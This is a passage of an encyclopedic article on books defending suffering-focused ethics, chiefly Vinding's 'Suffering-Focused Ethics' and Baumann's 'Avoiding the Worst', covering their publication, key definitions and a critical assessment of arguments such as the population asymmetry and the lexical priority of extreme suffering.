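# Books arguing for the prevention of worst-case futures, 2020–2023: Suffering-Focused Ethics, Avoiding the Worst and their reception

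## The books, their authors and the terms they use

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering, whether or not they also value other things. Between 2020 and 2023, a few writers close to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, published books defending such views. The two main ones are Magnus Vinding's *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) and Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022). Vinding argues that reducing extreme suffering should come before other moral aims. Baumann argues that there are strong reasons to make it a top priority to prevent futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale.

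Vinding's book is much longer. Rambling Readers, a book-listing site, lists it as a 297-page paperback published by Ratio Ethica on 27 May 2020. Vinding devotes eight chapters to arguing that suffering should have priority and ten more to how people can best reduce it. He opens with "The problem of suffering is the greatest problem of all", and adds that this was very much not the answer he wanted. He names no particular readership. He expects to challenge some of his readers' deepest convictions, and asks them to use the arguments to reflect on their priorities.

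Baumann wrote for a narrower audience. When he announced the book on the Effective Altruism Forum on 26 October 2022, he said he was addressing mainly longtermist effective altruists. Longtermism is the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. His subject is the s-risk, or suffering risk, which he defines as a risk that the future contains suffering on an astronomical and unprecedented scale, though other writers draw the boundary differently. He thought the effective altruism community somewhat neglected these risks, and there was no single comprehensive introduction to them. He hoped that one would strengthen interest and prompt further work. The book is 105 pages long, according to Mat Rozas's *Review of the book*. It has three parts, on what s-risks are, whether to focus on them, and how to reduce them.

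### The authors and their route to print

Vinding has a degree in mathematics from the University of Copenhagen. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Team* page, Baumann worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and did research on cooperative artificial intelligence at University College London. In 2020, he and Vinding founded the Center, a small non-profit that aims to reduce severe suffering among all sentient beings. Vinding says in *About* that he left in 2026 to pursue independent research.

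The Center for Reducing Suffering sets out the argument for its priorities in *About us*. It holds that suffering matters equally whoever feels it and whenever they feel it, including wild animals, invertebrates and any artificial beings that turn out to be sentient. Most sentient beings will, in expectation, live in the long-term future, so most of the effort should go towards that future. "In expectation" means multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of a trillion future beings therefore counts as a hundred billion, and a large population can dominate the sum even when nobody can be confident that it will exist. The argument also requires that people alive now can improve that future and can tell roughly how. The Center concedes that this is very uncertain, and warns that careless efforts might cause more suffering than they prevent.

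The Center for Reducing Suffering offers free e-book editions of both books, and its page for *Suffering-Focused Ethics* also offers a limited number of free printed copies.

Ratio Ethica appears to be Vinding's own imprint. He holds the copyright in the 2020 book, and no other author seems to have published under the name. His later collection, *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, also carries the imprint, and Apple Books lists its seller as Draft2Digital, a distributor that many self-publishing authors use. Baumann's book was published in a similar way. It went on sale through Amazon, with a free PDF also available, and AudiobooksNow lists the Center for Reducing Suffering as the publisher of the audiobook, released in April 2023.

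Neither book seems to have had a publisher independent of its author. An academic press normally sends a manuscript to specialists, who can ask for changes or advise against publication. Friends and colleagues may well have commented on drafts of both books, but an author who controls the imprint can overrule them. This matters less for philosophical arguments, which readers can check for themselves on the page. When an author summarises another philosopher's position or reports empirical research, readers rely more on the author's accuracy, and the lack of outside review is a reason to look up the source.

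### What counts as suffering

Vinding uses "suffering" to mean an overall bad state of feeling at a given moment, and "happiness" to mean an overall good one. He notes that an experience can include pain or bittersweet sorrow without being bad overall. By this definition, a runner whose legs ache but who is enjoying the race overall is not suffering. Vinding suspects that people often underestimate suffering because they confuse it with such passing aches within an agreeable experience. He adds that nobody can define suffering in more basic terms, just as nobody can define the experience of redness except by pointing to it.

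The definition makes the later arguments easier to assess because it rules out superficial counterexamples about sore muscles and sad films. But an observer cannot use it to determine when a mixed state becomes bad overall, which is a real difficulty with animals, since they cannot report how they feel.

Vinding takes the definition from Jamie Mayerfeld's *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (Oxford University Press, 1999), the main academic forerunner of these books. Mayerfeld, a political scientist at the University of Washington, thought that one could assign numbers to the intensity of such states, and that one judges another individual's feelings from all the available evidence, including testimony and facts about the individual's situation. His central claim is that people have a prima facie duty to relieve suffering, one that holds unless other duties override it. According to the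 bookseller momox books' description, he also holds that relieving suffering is morally more important than promoting happiness. Yet he denies that happiness and suffering are the only things that matter morally, so he gives suffering priority without being a utilitarian of any sort.

Extreme suffering is a narrower notion, and both the moral argument and the worry about the future rely on it. It is suffering so intense that the sufferer finds it unbearable and not worth enduring for the sake of any good. These authors are mainly concerned with suffering of this kind, rather than minor pain or boredom.

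### The range of suffering-focused views

The term "suffering-focused ethics" comes from Brian Tomasik, an essayist on suffering and the far future who now advises the Center. Vinding uses it as a practical label. He says it is meant to unite people with different theories behind the shared aim of reducing suffering, and is not meant as a new contribution to ethical theory.

Some of those theories are forms of utilitarianism. Classical utilitarianism is the view that the right act maximises happiness minus suffering, with equal weight given to each. Negative utilitarianism is the view that the right act minimises total suffering. Suppose that policy A would produce 10 units of happiness and 3 of suffering, and policy B would produce 2 units of happiness and 1 of suffering. A classical utilitarian would choose A, because its happiness minus suffering is 7, compared with 1 for B. A negative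 utilitarian would choose B, because it produces less suffering.

Some views fall between them. In a general introduction to the subject, Simon Knutsson and Vinding describe "weak negative" views, on which happiness or other goods have some value but reducing suffering is generally more important. Such a view can be modelled by multiplying suffering by a weight, w. Policy A then scores 10 − 3w and policy B scores 2 − w, so A scores higher when w is below 4 and B scores higher when w is above 4. Classical utilitarianism is the case where w equals 1.

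Knutsson and Vinding also count many non-utilitarian positions as suffering-focused. Some authors put a duty to minimise suffering at the centre and add rights that protect life and autonomy. In 1979 the philosopher Ohlsson proposed a categorical rule against benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if this means death, unbearable suffering or degradation for someone else. Others would give suffering priority in politics and public policy while leaving people freer in private life. One can also arrive at a focus on suffering indirectly, for instance by combining the belief that adding beings to the world does not make it better with other common moral ideas. Knutsson and Vinding accept that no sharp line separates suffering-focused views from the rest, and treat the difference as one of degree.

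This breadth matters for judging objections, because an argument that refutes strict negative utilitarianism may not affect a view that includes rights. Vinding defends two claims. The weaker is that reducing suffering deserves a foremost priority in practice, which entails, among other things, that it comes before making untroubled people happier. The stronger is that we should minimise extreme suffering in particular. He points out that the stronger claim implies the weaker, but not the reverse. The practical half of his book relies only on the weaker claim, so a reader who rejects the stronger one still has a reason to continue.

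### How Vinding changed his mind

Vinding used to be a classical utilitarian who focused mostly on happiness and, by his own account, rejected suffering-focused arguments out of hand. One such argument was that classical utilitarianism would, in theory, require torturing a person if others gained a "correspondingly greater" happiness. He would reply that such an act would never be optimal in practice.

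He now calls that reply a cop-out because it doesn't address the theoretical point. If imposing torture for the sake of joy is wrong, then a theory that makes it right in principle is flawed, even if the occasion never arises. He also thinks that a slightly different version of the case does arise. People have to choose between increasing future happiness and preventing future torment, and under classical utilitarianism, at least as many construe it, they should often choose the happiness, even though this leaves torment that someone could have prevented.

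This last step treats failing to prevent torture as much like inflicting it. Vinding argues for it by comparing two cases. Few people would accept a hundred dollars in exchange for somebody else being tortured for an hour. Giving up a hundred dollars to prevent an hour of torture feels quite different, although the possible outcomes are practically the same: a hundred dollars more and an hour of torture, or a hundred dollars less and none. He attributes the difference in feeling to "omission bias", the tendency to judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts. Someone who thinks that inflicting harm really is worse than allowing it can reject this argument. Classical utilitarians, whose view Vinding was leaving, cannot reject it on that ground, because they hold that only outcomes count.

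He admits that he held out so long partly because he shied away from the issue and gave virtually no thought to how bad suffering can get. He also came to believe that much of his concern for happiness had really been a concern to reduce suffering. This story helps explain why he later spends thirty pages on the biases that keep people from taking suffering seriously enough. It is weak evidence for his view, because someone who had moved in the opposite direction could tell a similar story about having neglected how good life can be.

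### How the books divide the work

Vinding argues mostly about values. The case for suffering-focused ethics takes up about 170 pages of his book and the practical part about 90, including a nine-page chapter on reducing s-risks. Baumann gives only one of his eleven chapters to whether we should focus on reducing suffering. Most of the others cover technology, the types of s-risk, the conditions that make them more likely, and remedies in moral advocacy, politics and the governance of new technologies.

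A thought experiment from Vinding's introduction helps to separate the two tasks. In a future population of 10³² people, 99.999999 per cent live extremely happy lives, and the other 10²⁴ people live lives full of extreme suffering. Whether the happiness of the majority could justify creating the lives of suffering is a question about values. How likely such a future is, what might cause it and whether anyone can do something about it now are questions of fact and strategy, which Vinding's moral arguments cannot settle.

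One can find Baumann's remedies worthwhile without accepting Vinding's ethics, since nearly every moral view counts torment on the scale he describes as a disaster. The Center for Reducing Suffering likewise says that virtually everyone can agree that such outcomes are worth avoiding. But the claim that avoiding them should come first requires further argument about the ethics, the probabilities and the prospects of success.

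Two of the three companion books are by Vinding. He announced *Reasoned Politics*, which sets out a path toward politics based on ethical reasoning and empirical evidence, in March 2022. His *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, released on 30 December 2022, collects 34 pieces, some with new arguments for suffering-focused views and some on practical questions. The Center for Reducing Suffering suggests reading *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020) first. Jonathan Leighton, who founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, published the third book, *The Tango of Ethics*, with an outside publisher, Imprint Academic. It came out as an e-book in December 2022 and, according to Entire Books, as a paperback on 3 January 2023. In his announcement, *New book*, Leighton describes his position as "xNU+", a form of negative utilitarianism that leaves room for self-preservation and the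 search for meaning.

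## Why suffering might count for more than happiness

Most people would think it wrong to conceive a child certain to live in constant agony, but few would think it wrong not to conceive a child who would have been happy. These judgements reflect what philosophers call the population asymmetry, the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create miserable lives but no strong moral reason to create happy ones. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson summed it up by saying that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Vinding opens his case with this asymmetry because so many beings might live in the future. Someone who accepts it has reason to work mainly on preventing future suffering, even if they weigh happiness and suffering equally for people alive today.

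### Creating lives and improving them

In *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Lukas Gloor and Adriano Mannino illustrate the asymmetry with two planets. On one, 1,000 beings live miserable lives, and the other is empty. A traveller who can reach only one planet must choose between giving the 1,000 the means to live happily and creating 1,000,000 happy beings on the empty planet. Gloor and Mannino expect many people would choose to help the 1,000.

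A classical utilitarian would usually go to the empty planet. If a happy life is worth *h* and a miserable one −*m*, making 1,000 miserable lives happy adds 1,000 × (*h* + *m*), while creating 1,000,000 happy lives adds 1,000,000 × *h*. Helping is therefore better only if *m* is more than 999 times *h*.

But the 1,000 already exist, and someone might favour them for that reason alone. So Gloor and Mannino also ask whether it would be worse for 1,000 happy beings to become miserable or for 1,000,000 new miserable beings to come into existence. They think nearly everyone would find the second outcome worse. They infer that we care equally about suffering in actual and potential beings, but care more about happiness in actual beings than in potential ones. Classical utilitarians agree about this case, so the dispute is only about the earlier one.

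The asymmetry still needs a justification. One can start from the principle that an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. If existing can't be better or worse for anyone than never existing, then creating a happy person does not improve the world, but creating a miserable person does not make it worse either. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) explain in *Population ethical intuitions* that one can get the asymmetry by adding that people can be worse off for having been created, but never better off. That premise is very close to the claim in dispute, although they cite work by Jacob Nebel that makes it more defensible than it looks.

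The philosopher Christoph Fehige reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about preferences. He holds that we ought to satisfy the preferences people have, but that we do no good by creating a new preference and then satisfying it. Since a frustrated preference still makes the world worse, adding a person with 1,000 desires, 999 of them fulfilled, would make the world slightly worse. The argument depends on the premise that preferences matter only when they go unmet. Vinding also needs a link between preferences and feelings, since he defines happiness and suffering as feelings, but he says only that preferences and feelings are closely related.

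David Benatar goes further and argues that coming into existence is always a harm. His argument has four parts:

1. The presence of pain is bad.
2. The presence of pleasure is good.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody is there to enjoy it.
4. The absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it.

Benatar argues that someone who is never born avoids pain, which is good, and misses pleasure, which is not bad. Since anyone who is born experiences some pain as well as pleasure, he concludes that never existing is always better.

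Benatar's argument depends on treating absent pain and absent pleasure differently. If a good always needs somebody to enjoy it, a child who is never born gains nothing by avoiding pain. Dropping that requirement means that a world without the child's pleasure is worse than it might have been, as a classical utilitarian would say. Benatar replies that happiness is valuable because it makes people's lives go better, and that people aren't mere vessels for producing it. But one could equally say that suffering is bad because it makes people's lives go worse, which would undermine his claim about absent pain. Vinding does not rely on Benatar's conclusion and thinks the milder asymmetry is enough.

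Classical utilitarians can explain why we don't blame the childless couple. Raising a child is a great sacrifice, and people rarely blame others for declining to make one, even when it would do good. This explanation doesn't apply to the two planets, where the traveller would sacrifice the same amount on either trip. There, unless the misery is extraordinarily deep, the utilitarian has to accept the unpopular answer and leave the 1,000 in misery.

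### Happiness as the absence of suffering

A theory of happiness that goes back at least to Epicurus would explain the population asymmetry. Epicurus thought that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain is gone, and Schopenhauer thought that satisfaction was only release from a want. Vinding finds a similar idea in several Buddhist traditions. Gloor's modern version, which he calls tranquilism, holds that a state of consciousness is bad if and only if it contains a craving for change. On this view, euphoria, quiet contentment and non-existence are equally good as far as experience goes, because none contains such a craving. Adding a happy being to an empty planet therefore can't make things better, but adding a miserable one makes them worse.

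People pursue pleasure and often accept some pain to get it. Vinding suggests that they are trying to escape dissatisfaction, much of it so familiar that they no longer notice it. For example, visiting a friend we have been longing to see ends the longing. He also distinguishes the claim that happiness is only the absence of suffering from the claim that happiness may feel like much more than that but is valuable because suffering is absent. Someone can accept the second claim and still agree that bliss feels quite different from contentment.

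Gloor and Mannino test the idea with a thought experiment in which 1,000 Buddhist monks are meditating in a temple in perfect contentment. The temple will collapse in ten minutes and kill them all, and nobody can prevent it. Pressing a button would fill the temple with a harmless gas that causes extreme euphoria. Gloor and Mannino think pressing it would be nice, but not particularly important. By contrast, nobody thinks it is unimportant whether 1,000 people in mild pain are put into agony.

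A classical utilitarian would press the button because it would give the monks 10,000 minutes of euphoria between them, about a week's worth for one person. The monks want nothing more than they have, but it doesn't follow that nothing could be better for them. People who had never heard music might not miss it, but might still gain a great deal from hearing it. A tranquilist could answer that any gain must come from removing some dissatisfaction they hadn't noticed. That may sometimes be right, but if every pleasure counts as evidence of a hidden dissatisfaction, no experience of pleasure could count against the theory.

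Vinding also describes a less strict version, on which bliss really is better than contentment, but never by enough to compete with relieving suffering.

### What ten years of bliss might be worth

A reader who thinks bliss is good in itself might still give suffering much more weight. Vinding asks how much of the very worst suffering someone would endure in exchange for ten years of maximal bliss, if the alternative were a neutral, untroubled state. He expects many people to refuse any amount. A few might accept a whole day, and he thinks they are among those who would accept the most. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so he infers that even these people weigh the worst suffering about 3,650 times as heavily as the greatest happiness.

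Accepting one trade only sets an upper limit on the weight a person gives to suffering. Someone who would accept one day but refuse two gives it a weight between 1,825 and 3,650, assuming the second day is as bad as the first. Vinding is also guessing what people would say. But he does not need an exact figure, since any weight in the hundreds or thousands would be a strong reason to put suffering first in practice.

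A ratio of 3,650 to 1 would not justify giving suffering absolute priority, because it is finite and enough bliss would still outweigh the day of torment. In Vinding's imagined future of 10³² people, there are about 100 million extremely happy people for every one in extreme suffering. If each life of suffering counts 3,650 times as much as a happy life, the happiness still outweighs the suffering about 27,000 times over. Condemning that future requires a much larger weight or the claim that no amount of happiness could make up for such lives. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) argues that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being can compensate for it, but he derives this from further principles about comparing populations.

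Classical utilitarians can also accept the 3,650 to 1 ratio by saying that a day of the worst torture contains 3,650 times as much suffering as a day of the greatest bliss contains happiness. Vinding himself presents the ratio as a difference in quantity. He adds that suffering is easier to cause than happiness. One bad fall can leave someone in pain for life, but no single event can guarantee lasting joy, and people get used to pleasure more readily than to pain. The philosopher Toby Ord has observed that, even by classical utilitarian standards, concentrating on eliminating suffering seems to produce more value than giving equal attention to suffering and happiness. That could change if someone found a cheap way to make people extremely happy.

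### Psychological impact and moral weight

To support the idea that bad states affect people more deeply than good ones, Vinding cites *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, a well-known review of psychological research on everyday events, trauma, close relationships, social networks and learning. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) found that bad parents and bad feedback have more impact than good ones, and that people process bad information more thoroughly. People also form bad impressions faster and are slower to give them up. Baumeister and colleagues found hardly any exceptions, and the pattern remained after controlling for other explanations, such as how much bad things stand out.

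Much of this research is about how much influence an experience has, which is different from how bad it feels. An insult may occupy someone's thoughts for longer than a compliment does. If it also makes them unhappy for longer, a classical utilitarian has already counted the extra unhappiness, and the finding gives no reason to count it twice. The finding also doesn't show whether people's lives contain more bad than good, since good events may be much more common. One of the review's authors still knew of no genuine exceptions to the greater power of bad things when he discussed the work in *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*, published by the British Psychological Society.

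The pattern has a plausible evolutionary explanation. A fatal injury ends an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas a missed chance to mate usually reduces them much less. Some critics infer that evolution has skewed our intuitions towards the negative and that we should not trust them, an objection that the Center for Reducing Suffering discusses in its *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*. But evolution could also have made pain feel more intense than pleasure, in which case the difference is real and classical utilitarians should count it. The objection works only if evolution distorted our judgements about experiences as well as the experiences themselves.

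### What people say when asked

Vinding often appeals to what most people would say. Caviola and colleagues put questions of this kind to 5,776 participants in nine experiments. In the first, they asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the others extremely unhappy, as if being tortured. On average, participants thought about 75 per cent would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing, or three happy people for each unhappy one. They gave almost the same answer when asked how much of a single life would have to be happy. But being tortured is probably more intense than falling in love, so they may simply have been weighing a larger amount of suffering.

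A second experiment, with 356 people, used a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss). The table compares the average answers with the answers a classical utilitarian would give if they took the scale literally, counting mild states as 1 and extreme ones as 100.

| People in the imagined world | Average share who must be happy | Classical utilitarian's minimum |
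|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy or extremely unhappy | 72% | just over 50% |
| Mildly happy or extremely unhappy | 82% | just over 99% |
| Extremely happy or mildly unhappy | 62% | about 1% |
| Mildly happy or mildly unhappy | 65% | just over 50% |

When the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme, participants required less happiness to outweigh the suffering than a utilitarian would. On average, they would have approved of a world with 18 people in the worst agony imaginable for every 82 who felt slightly better than neutral. They probably weren't applying a consistent exchange rate, so inferring one from their answers calls for caution. Bruno Contestabile's *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the asymmetry from these surveys to the World Happiness Report and gets a negative total for the world, but the reliability of that result depends on the weights he uses.

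Caviola and colleagues then told another 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and equally intense. The average share of happy people required fell to about 61 per cent, or roughly 1.5 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51 per cent, which is what a classical utilitarian would say. This result is the study's best evidence that people give suffering slightly more moral weight than happiness.

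The population asymmetry received less support. In two further experiments, participants rated how much better or worse a world would become if one very happy or very unhappy person joined it. They thought the happy person made it better by about as much as the unhappy person made it worse, even if the world had been empty before. The philosopher William MacAskill has cited this result in support of creating happy people. Vinding replies in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* that the same study found asymmetries when participants judged whole populations and whole lives. Both are right about the results, but the question about adding one person tested Narveson's slogan most directly, and participants did not share his neutrality about making happy people.

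Other surveys found much stronger aversion to suffering. In a pilot study reported in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, 172 people said what mix of happy and unhappy people would make them press a button to create a new world. On average, they wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. In *A Small Mechanical Turk Survey on Ethics and Animal Welfare*, Tomasik asked 99 people in 2015 whether they would be burned for one minute in return for extra years of happy life. About 45 per cent said that no number of years would be enough, though he warns that others need to repeat the survey with different questions. People may be reluctant to press the button or be burned for reasons other than the value of the outcome, such as fear or a sense of responsibility. But it's hard to dismiss so many outright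 refusals, which don't show up in an average.

### Happiness at other people's expense

Someone who would accept a day of agony for their own future bliss might still think it wrong to make the same trade with another person's agony. Vinding imagines a torture broadcast for the enjoyment of billions. If happiness can always outweigh suffering, then with enough viewers the torture becomes a duty. Our revulsion may come from the cruelty or the violation of the victim's rights, so he also compares two cases in which the act is the same and only its purpose differs. A tortures B either to give pleasure to C, who knows nothing about it, or to save C from even more torture. Vinding thinks only the second could be permissible, no matter how much pleasure C would get.

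Gloor and Mannino give a gentler example. Someone walks barefoot over hot sand to enjoy a swim, and it seems worth it. They then imagine a computer that can create separate moments of experience, 10 per cent of them painful walks over sand and 90 per cent happy swims, with no memory or anticipation connecting them. Whoever feels the hot sand never gets the swim, so it is much less obvious that anyone should run the program.

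In line with these reactions, Derek Parfit, a founder of population ethics, defended the principle that benefits to someone who is already well off can't compensate for another person's burdens. He called it "clearly true", but made an exception for benefits to people the burdened person loves. Yet Parfit also thought that some people's good lives could compensate for other people's bad ones, and Vinding complains that Parfit never explained how both views could be right.

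A classical utilitarian can say that no real broadcast would give viewers enough pleasure to justify torture, and that a firm rule against torture does the most good. Like a reply Vinding himself once gave, this doesn't address whether enough pleasure would justify the torture in principle. Classical utilitarians who answer that question have to say that it would.

They have a better reply when the suffering is milder or less certain. Holiday traffic injures people who never agreed to the risk, yet few of us think all pleasure trips are wrong. Vinding grants that his claim is less plausible the milder the suffering is, but he doubts that we may cause anyone even a slightly bad moment to please people who are already doing fine. If he replied that holidays prevent suffering by relieving stress and boredom, he would be relying on the theory that happiness is the absence of suffering, which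 he says this argument doesn't require.

### Helping the worst off

In his sixth chapter, Vinding argues that many familiar moral theories also lead to a focus on suffering. Prioritarians hold that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. T. M. Scanlon accepts only moral principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the people who suffer most would have the strongest complaints. John Rawls asked what rules we would choose for society if we did not know which person we would be. Vinding extends the question to all sentient beings and thinks that anyone who might be a victim of the worst suffering would make reducing it a leading principle.

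These theories mostly support helping those who are badly off, and prioritarians still value making contented people happier. A classical utilitarian could also reply to Rawls that someone with an equal chance of being anyone might choose the rules that offer the best average life, and accept a small risk of a terrible one.

Vinding's argument from diminishing returns depends more directly on the size of the future. Thomas Hurka argued that each additional happy person adds less value as the population grows, but Parfit held that the badness of extra suffering never declines. Caviola and colleagues found something similar when they asked 789 people to choose between a smaller civilisation and one ten times as large. If everyone was happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion. If everyone was miserable, they preferred the smaller civilisation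 every time, and more strongly as the numbers rose. They also became less keen on large civilisations whose members were neither happy nor unhappy, so some may have worried about overcrowding despite being told there would be none. The difference between happy and unhappy civilisations remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

Suppose that all the happiness in the world can never be worth more than 1,000 units, that each miserable life subtracts one unit, and that one person in a million is miserable. A world of more than a billion people would then have more than 1,000 miserable lives and be worse than nothing. Yet the proportion of miserable people would be the same as in a small population, and nobody's life would be any worse. Vinding thinks this kind of reasoning makes it more important to avoid a large civilisation full of suffering the larger we expect the future to be. Parfit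 found diminishing value more plausible for happiness than for suffering, but he eventually rejected the idea because of what it implied.

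## Whether anything can outweigh extreme suffering

A weight of 3,650 to 1 would still let enough bliss make up for torture. Vinding wants to rule this out. In his fourth chapter, he defends his Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering, which puts the worst sufferers' interest in escaping their suffering before everything else.

Vinding thinks people who disagree with him usually take their own view for granted. In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, an earlier version of the chapter, he notes that the classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick never, to his knowledge, argued that some amount of happiness could outweigh any instance of suffering. In *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering* (Vinding, 2020), he adds that it isn't obvious what "outweighing" means here or what would justify it. He accepts that we have no reason to assume the opposite either,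 so both sides need an argument.

### The sufferer's verdict

His own argument has three premises:

1. Some suffering is unbearable, in the sense that the person cannot consent to it even by trying their hardest.
2. While it lasts, that person judges that no good could outweigh it.
3. No other point of view can overrule that judgement, including the same person's point of view at another time.

He concludes that we should minimise the amount of such suffering before we pursue any other aim.

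The third premise matters most to the argument. We normally find out whether a pleasure is worth some pain by asking the person who has both. This method fails when the answers conflict. Someone in agony may judge that no happiness could make up for it, while someone in rapture may judge that it would make up for any agony. Vinding doubts that anybody has ever been that happy, but his argument doesn't depend on this doubt. When the judgments conflict, he sides with whoever is worst off.

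He supports this with a case about two children and a roller coaster. One child would find the ride very pleasant and the other very unpleasant. Either both ride or neither does, and both will be perfectly fine if they stay on the ground. He thinks the commonsense view is that neither should ride, and that this arguably holds even if many more children wanted to. In the earlier essay, Vinding guesses that a significant fraction of people would agree no matter how many children would enjoy the ride. An unpleasant roller coaster ride is far from extreme suffering, so he infers that the worst suffering must have a much stronger claim.

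The case is persuasive with two children but less so with a million. It is also about one child's suffering and other children's pleasure, so it doesn't help us decide which judgment to trust when one person has changed their mind.

Vinding's main example of one person's judgment on this question is that of Dax Cowart, a pilot. In 1973, when Cowart was 25, a gas explosion killed his father and severely burned two thirds of Cowart's skin. Doctors treated him against his will for 14 months, during which he tried several times to kill himself. He later earned a law degree, married and called himself happy, but he still wished he had died and believed that no happiness could compensate for what he had gone through.

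Cowart is a powerful example because his later verdict agreed with his earlier one. But if we believe him partly because he still held his view years later, in comfort, then we should presumably also listen to someone who begged to die and was later glad to have lived. Under Premise 3, we would disregard that person. Vinding gives some weight to reflection, since he remarks that some people endorse the negative verdict afterwards and doubts that anyone would still endorse the all-outweighing rapture once it had passed.

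Judgements made beforehand raise the same difficulty. One reviewer of the book suggested that love and comradeship seem to override suffering. People tell their lovers that they would go to hell and back for them, and soldiers risk terrible injuries for the others in their unit. Vinding could reply that they make these promises in comfort, and that once the agony begins, the lover will want it to stop more than anything and will take the promise back. But that only shows that the lover's resolve has given way, and the love may still be worth what the lover thought it was. Similarly, a soldier who gives up his comrades' names under torture may be ashamed of it the next day, and his giving in doesn't show that he had overestimated what they were worth.

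The best argument for premise 3 is that the sufferer knows something the rest of us don't. Vinding quotes survivors who found torture impossible to convey, among them Jean Améry, a Belgian resistance worker, who reported that nothing could have prepared him for the Gestapo's first blow. Vinding says that although he often writes about suffering, he is always unpleasantly surprised by how bad it is when it comes. He compares this to the way we see only one picture at a time when each eye looks at a different one. If people in comfort can't imagine agony, they are poor judges of what would make up for it. But people in agony can't easily imagine happiness either, and a fair comparison would require grasping both at once.

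In his next chapter, Vinding offers a more radical defence. He argues that a person is a series of separate moments of consciousness, and that later moments are as much "others" to the present one as strangers are. A contented survivor would then have no more authority to approve of the earlier agony than a stranger who had benefited from it. This would justify premise 3, but it would also imply that an athlete who trains through misery for the joy of winning is making one being suffer for another's pleasure.

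Vinding allows readers to limit his principle to trade-offs between different people, which he considers the more important case. This retreat seems sensible because it gives up the claim about Cowart's own life but keeps the one that matters most for the far future, where the beings in torment would mostly not be the happy ones.

The objection Vinding finds strongest at first sight is that keeping the person one loves most alive would be worth one instance of the worst suffering. He replies that the alternative must be a painless death that causes nobody grief, since otherwise we are only weighing suffering against suffering. He adds that we cannot assume a stranger will do the suffering. The choice is then between the loved one dying painlessly now and living on after agony so bad that, while it lasts, they would rather die. Vinding finds it clearer than ever that the painless death is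 better.

Many people will disagree. Suppose a person faces an hour of agony followed by fifty good years, and asks in advance to live. Refusing them doesn't seem very sympathetic. Vinding can reply that they would change their mind during that hour, but this relies on premise 3 again.

Most sufferers never tell anyone whether their suffering is unbearable. Animals can't, and nobody can question a person who is burning. Vinding therefore extends the principle to any suffering that feels as intense as the suffering people judge unbearable. In practice, he says, we can only estimate where such suffering is likely to occur and try to reduce it.

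### Whether suffering contains an "ought"

In his fifth chapter, Vinding defends a version of the principle as a moral truth. He is a moral realist, meaning he thinks some things really are better or worse, whatever anybody believes about them. He argues that suffering is bad in itself, that its badness gives us a reason to prevent it, and that extreme suffering gives us a stronger reason than anything else can. He concludes that we ought to minimise extreme suffering.

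Vinding doesn't think anyone can prove the first premise. He says that when we suffer, we feel directly that this ought not to be happening, and that asking for proof is like asking for proof that red is a colour. Many philosophers hold that no statement about how the world is can tell us how it ought to be. Vinding replies that it can if some states of the world have an "ought" built into them. He compares denying that facts can include an "ought" to believing in lines but not in vectors, which, unlike mere lines, point in a direction.

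The analogy makes his claim easier to picture but gives no reason to believe it. His opponents can accept vectors in mathematics and still doubt that anything in the world points to what we should do.

The reviewer who raised love and comradeship also objected that other feelings seem just as compelling. When a man pushes in front of you in a queue, you may feel an undeniable urge to hit him, yet you ought not to. Vinding could reply that anger is about the man and can rest on a mistake about what he deserves, whereas the feeling that suffering ought to stop is about the suffering itself. That is a fair defence of the first premise, but the example still counts against the second. A furious person can feel that nothing matters as much as getting even. The second premise is a claim about the strength of a reason, and the force of a feeling is poor evidence of how strong a reason it provides.

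One might also accept that John's agony gives John a reason to act but deny that it gives anyone else one. Vinding answers that acting takes time, so John can only ever help a slightly later John, whose pain he doesn't yet feel. If that pain gives him a reason to act, other people's pain should too. This argument again relies on the view that a person is a series of separate moments. Someone who thinks John has a special stake in his own future can reject the argument, though they may have other reasons to care about strangers.

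To support the second premise, Vinding imagines two rooms. In one, the greatest scientists who will ever live are making discoveries of no practical use. In the other, a person is burning alive and will keep burning for as long as the scientists work. He thinks we should clearly stop the scientists at once, and that the same holds for anything else we might put in their room. The case is convincing for useless knowledge. For happiness, the most obvious thing to weigh against suffering, he relies on arguments from his earlier chapters, most of which support giving suffering strong but not absolute priority.

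Vinding thinks that only direct experience can confirm his premises, and he grants that his argument may do little to convince a sceptic. He believes that people who had been through the very worst suffering would agree with him, and cites Cowart. Researchers could ask many more survivors whether they agree. If some didn't, he could reply that their suffering can't have been extreme enough, but then no testimony could count against his view.

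Vinding points out that readers can reject the whole chapter and still accept the principle. He nonetheless thinks moral realism matters in practice, and cites an experiment by Young and Durwin in which people primed with it were twice as likely to donate to charity as those in the control group. He adds that this isn't his reason for believing in moral realism.

### A series of slightly milder pains

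Vinding gives extreme suffering lexical priority over everything else. The term comes from dictionary order, in which every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B, whatever letters follow. Someone who holds this view compares two outcomes first by how much extreme suffering they contain, and considers anything else only to break a tie. On this view, one person roasting in a brazen bull, a hollow metal bull with a fire underneath, is worse than any number of people with mild headaches.

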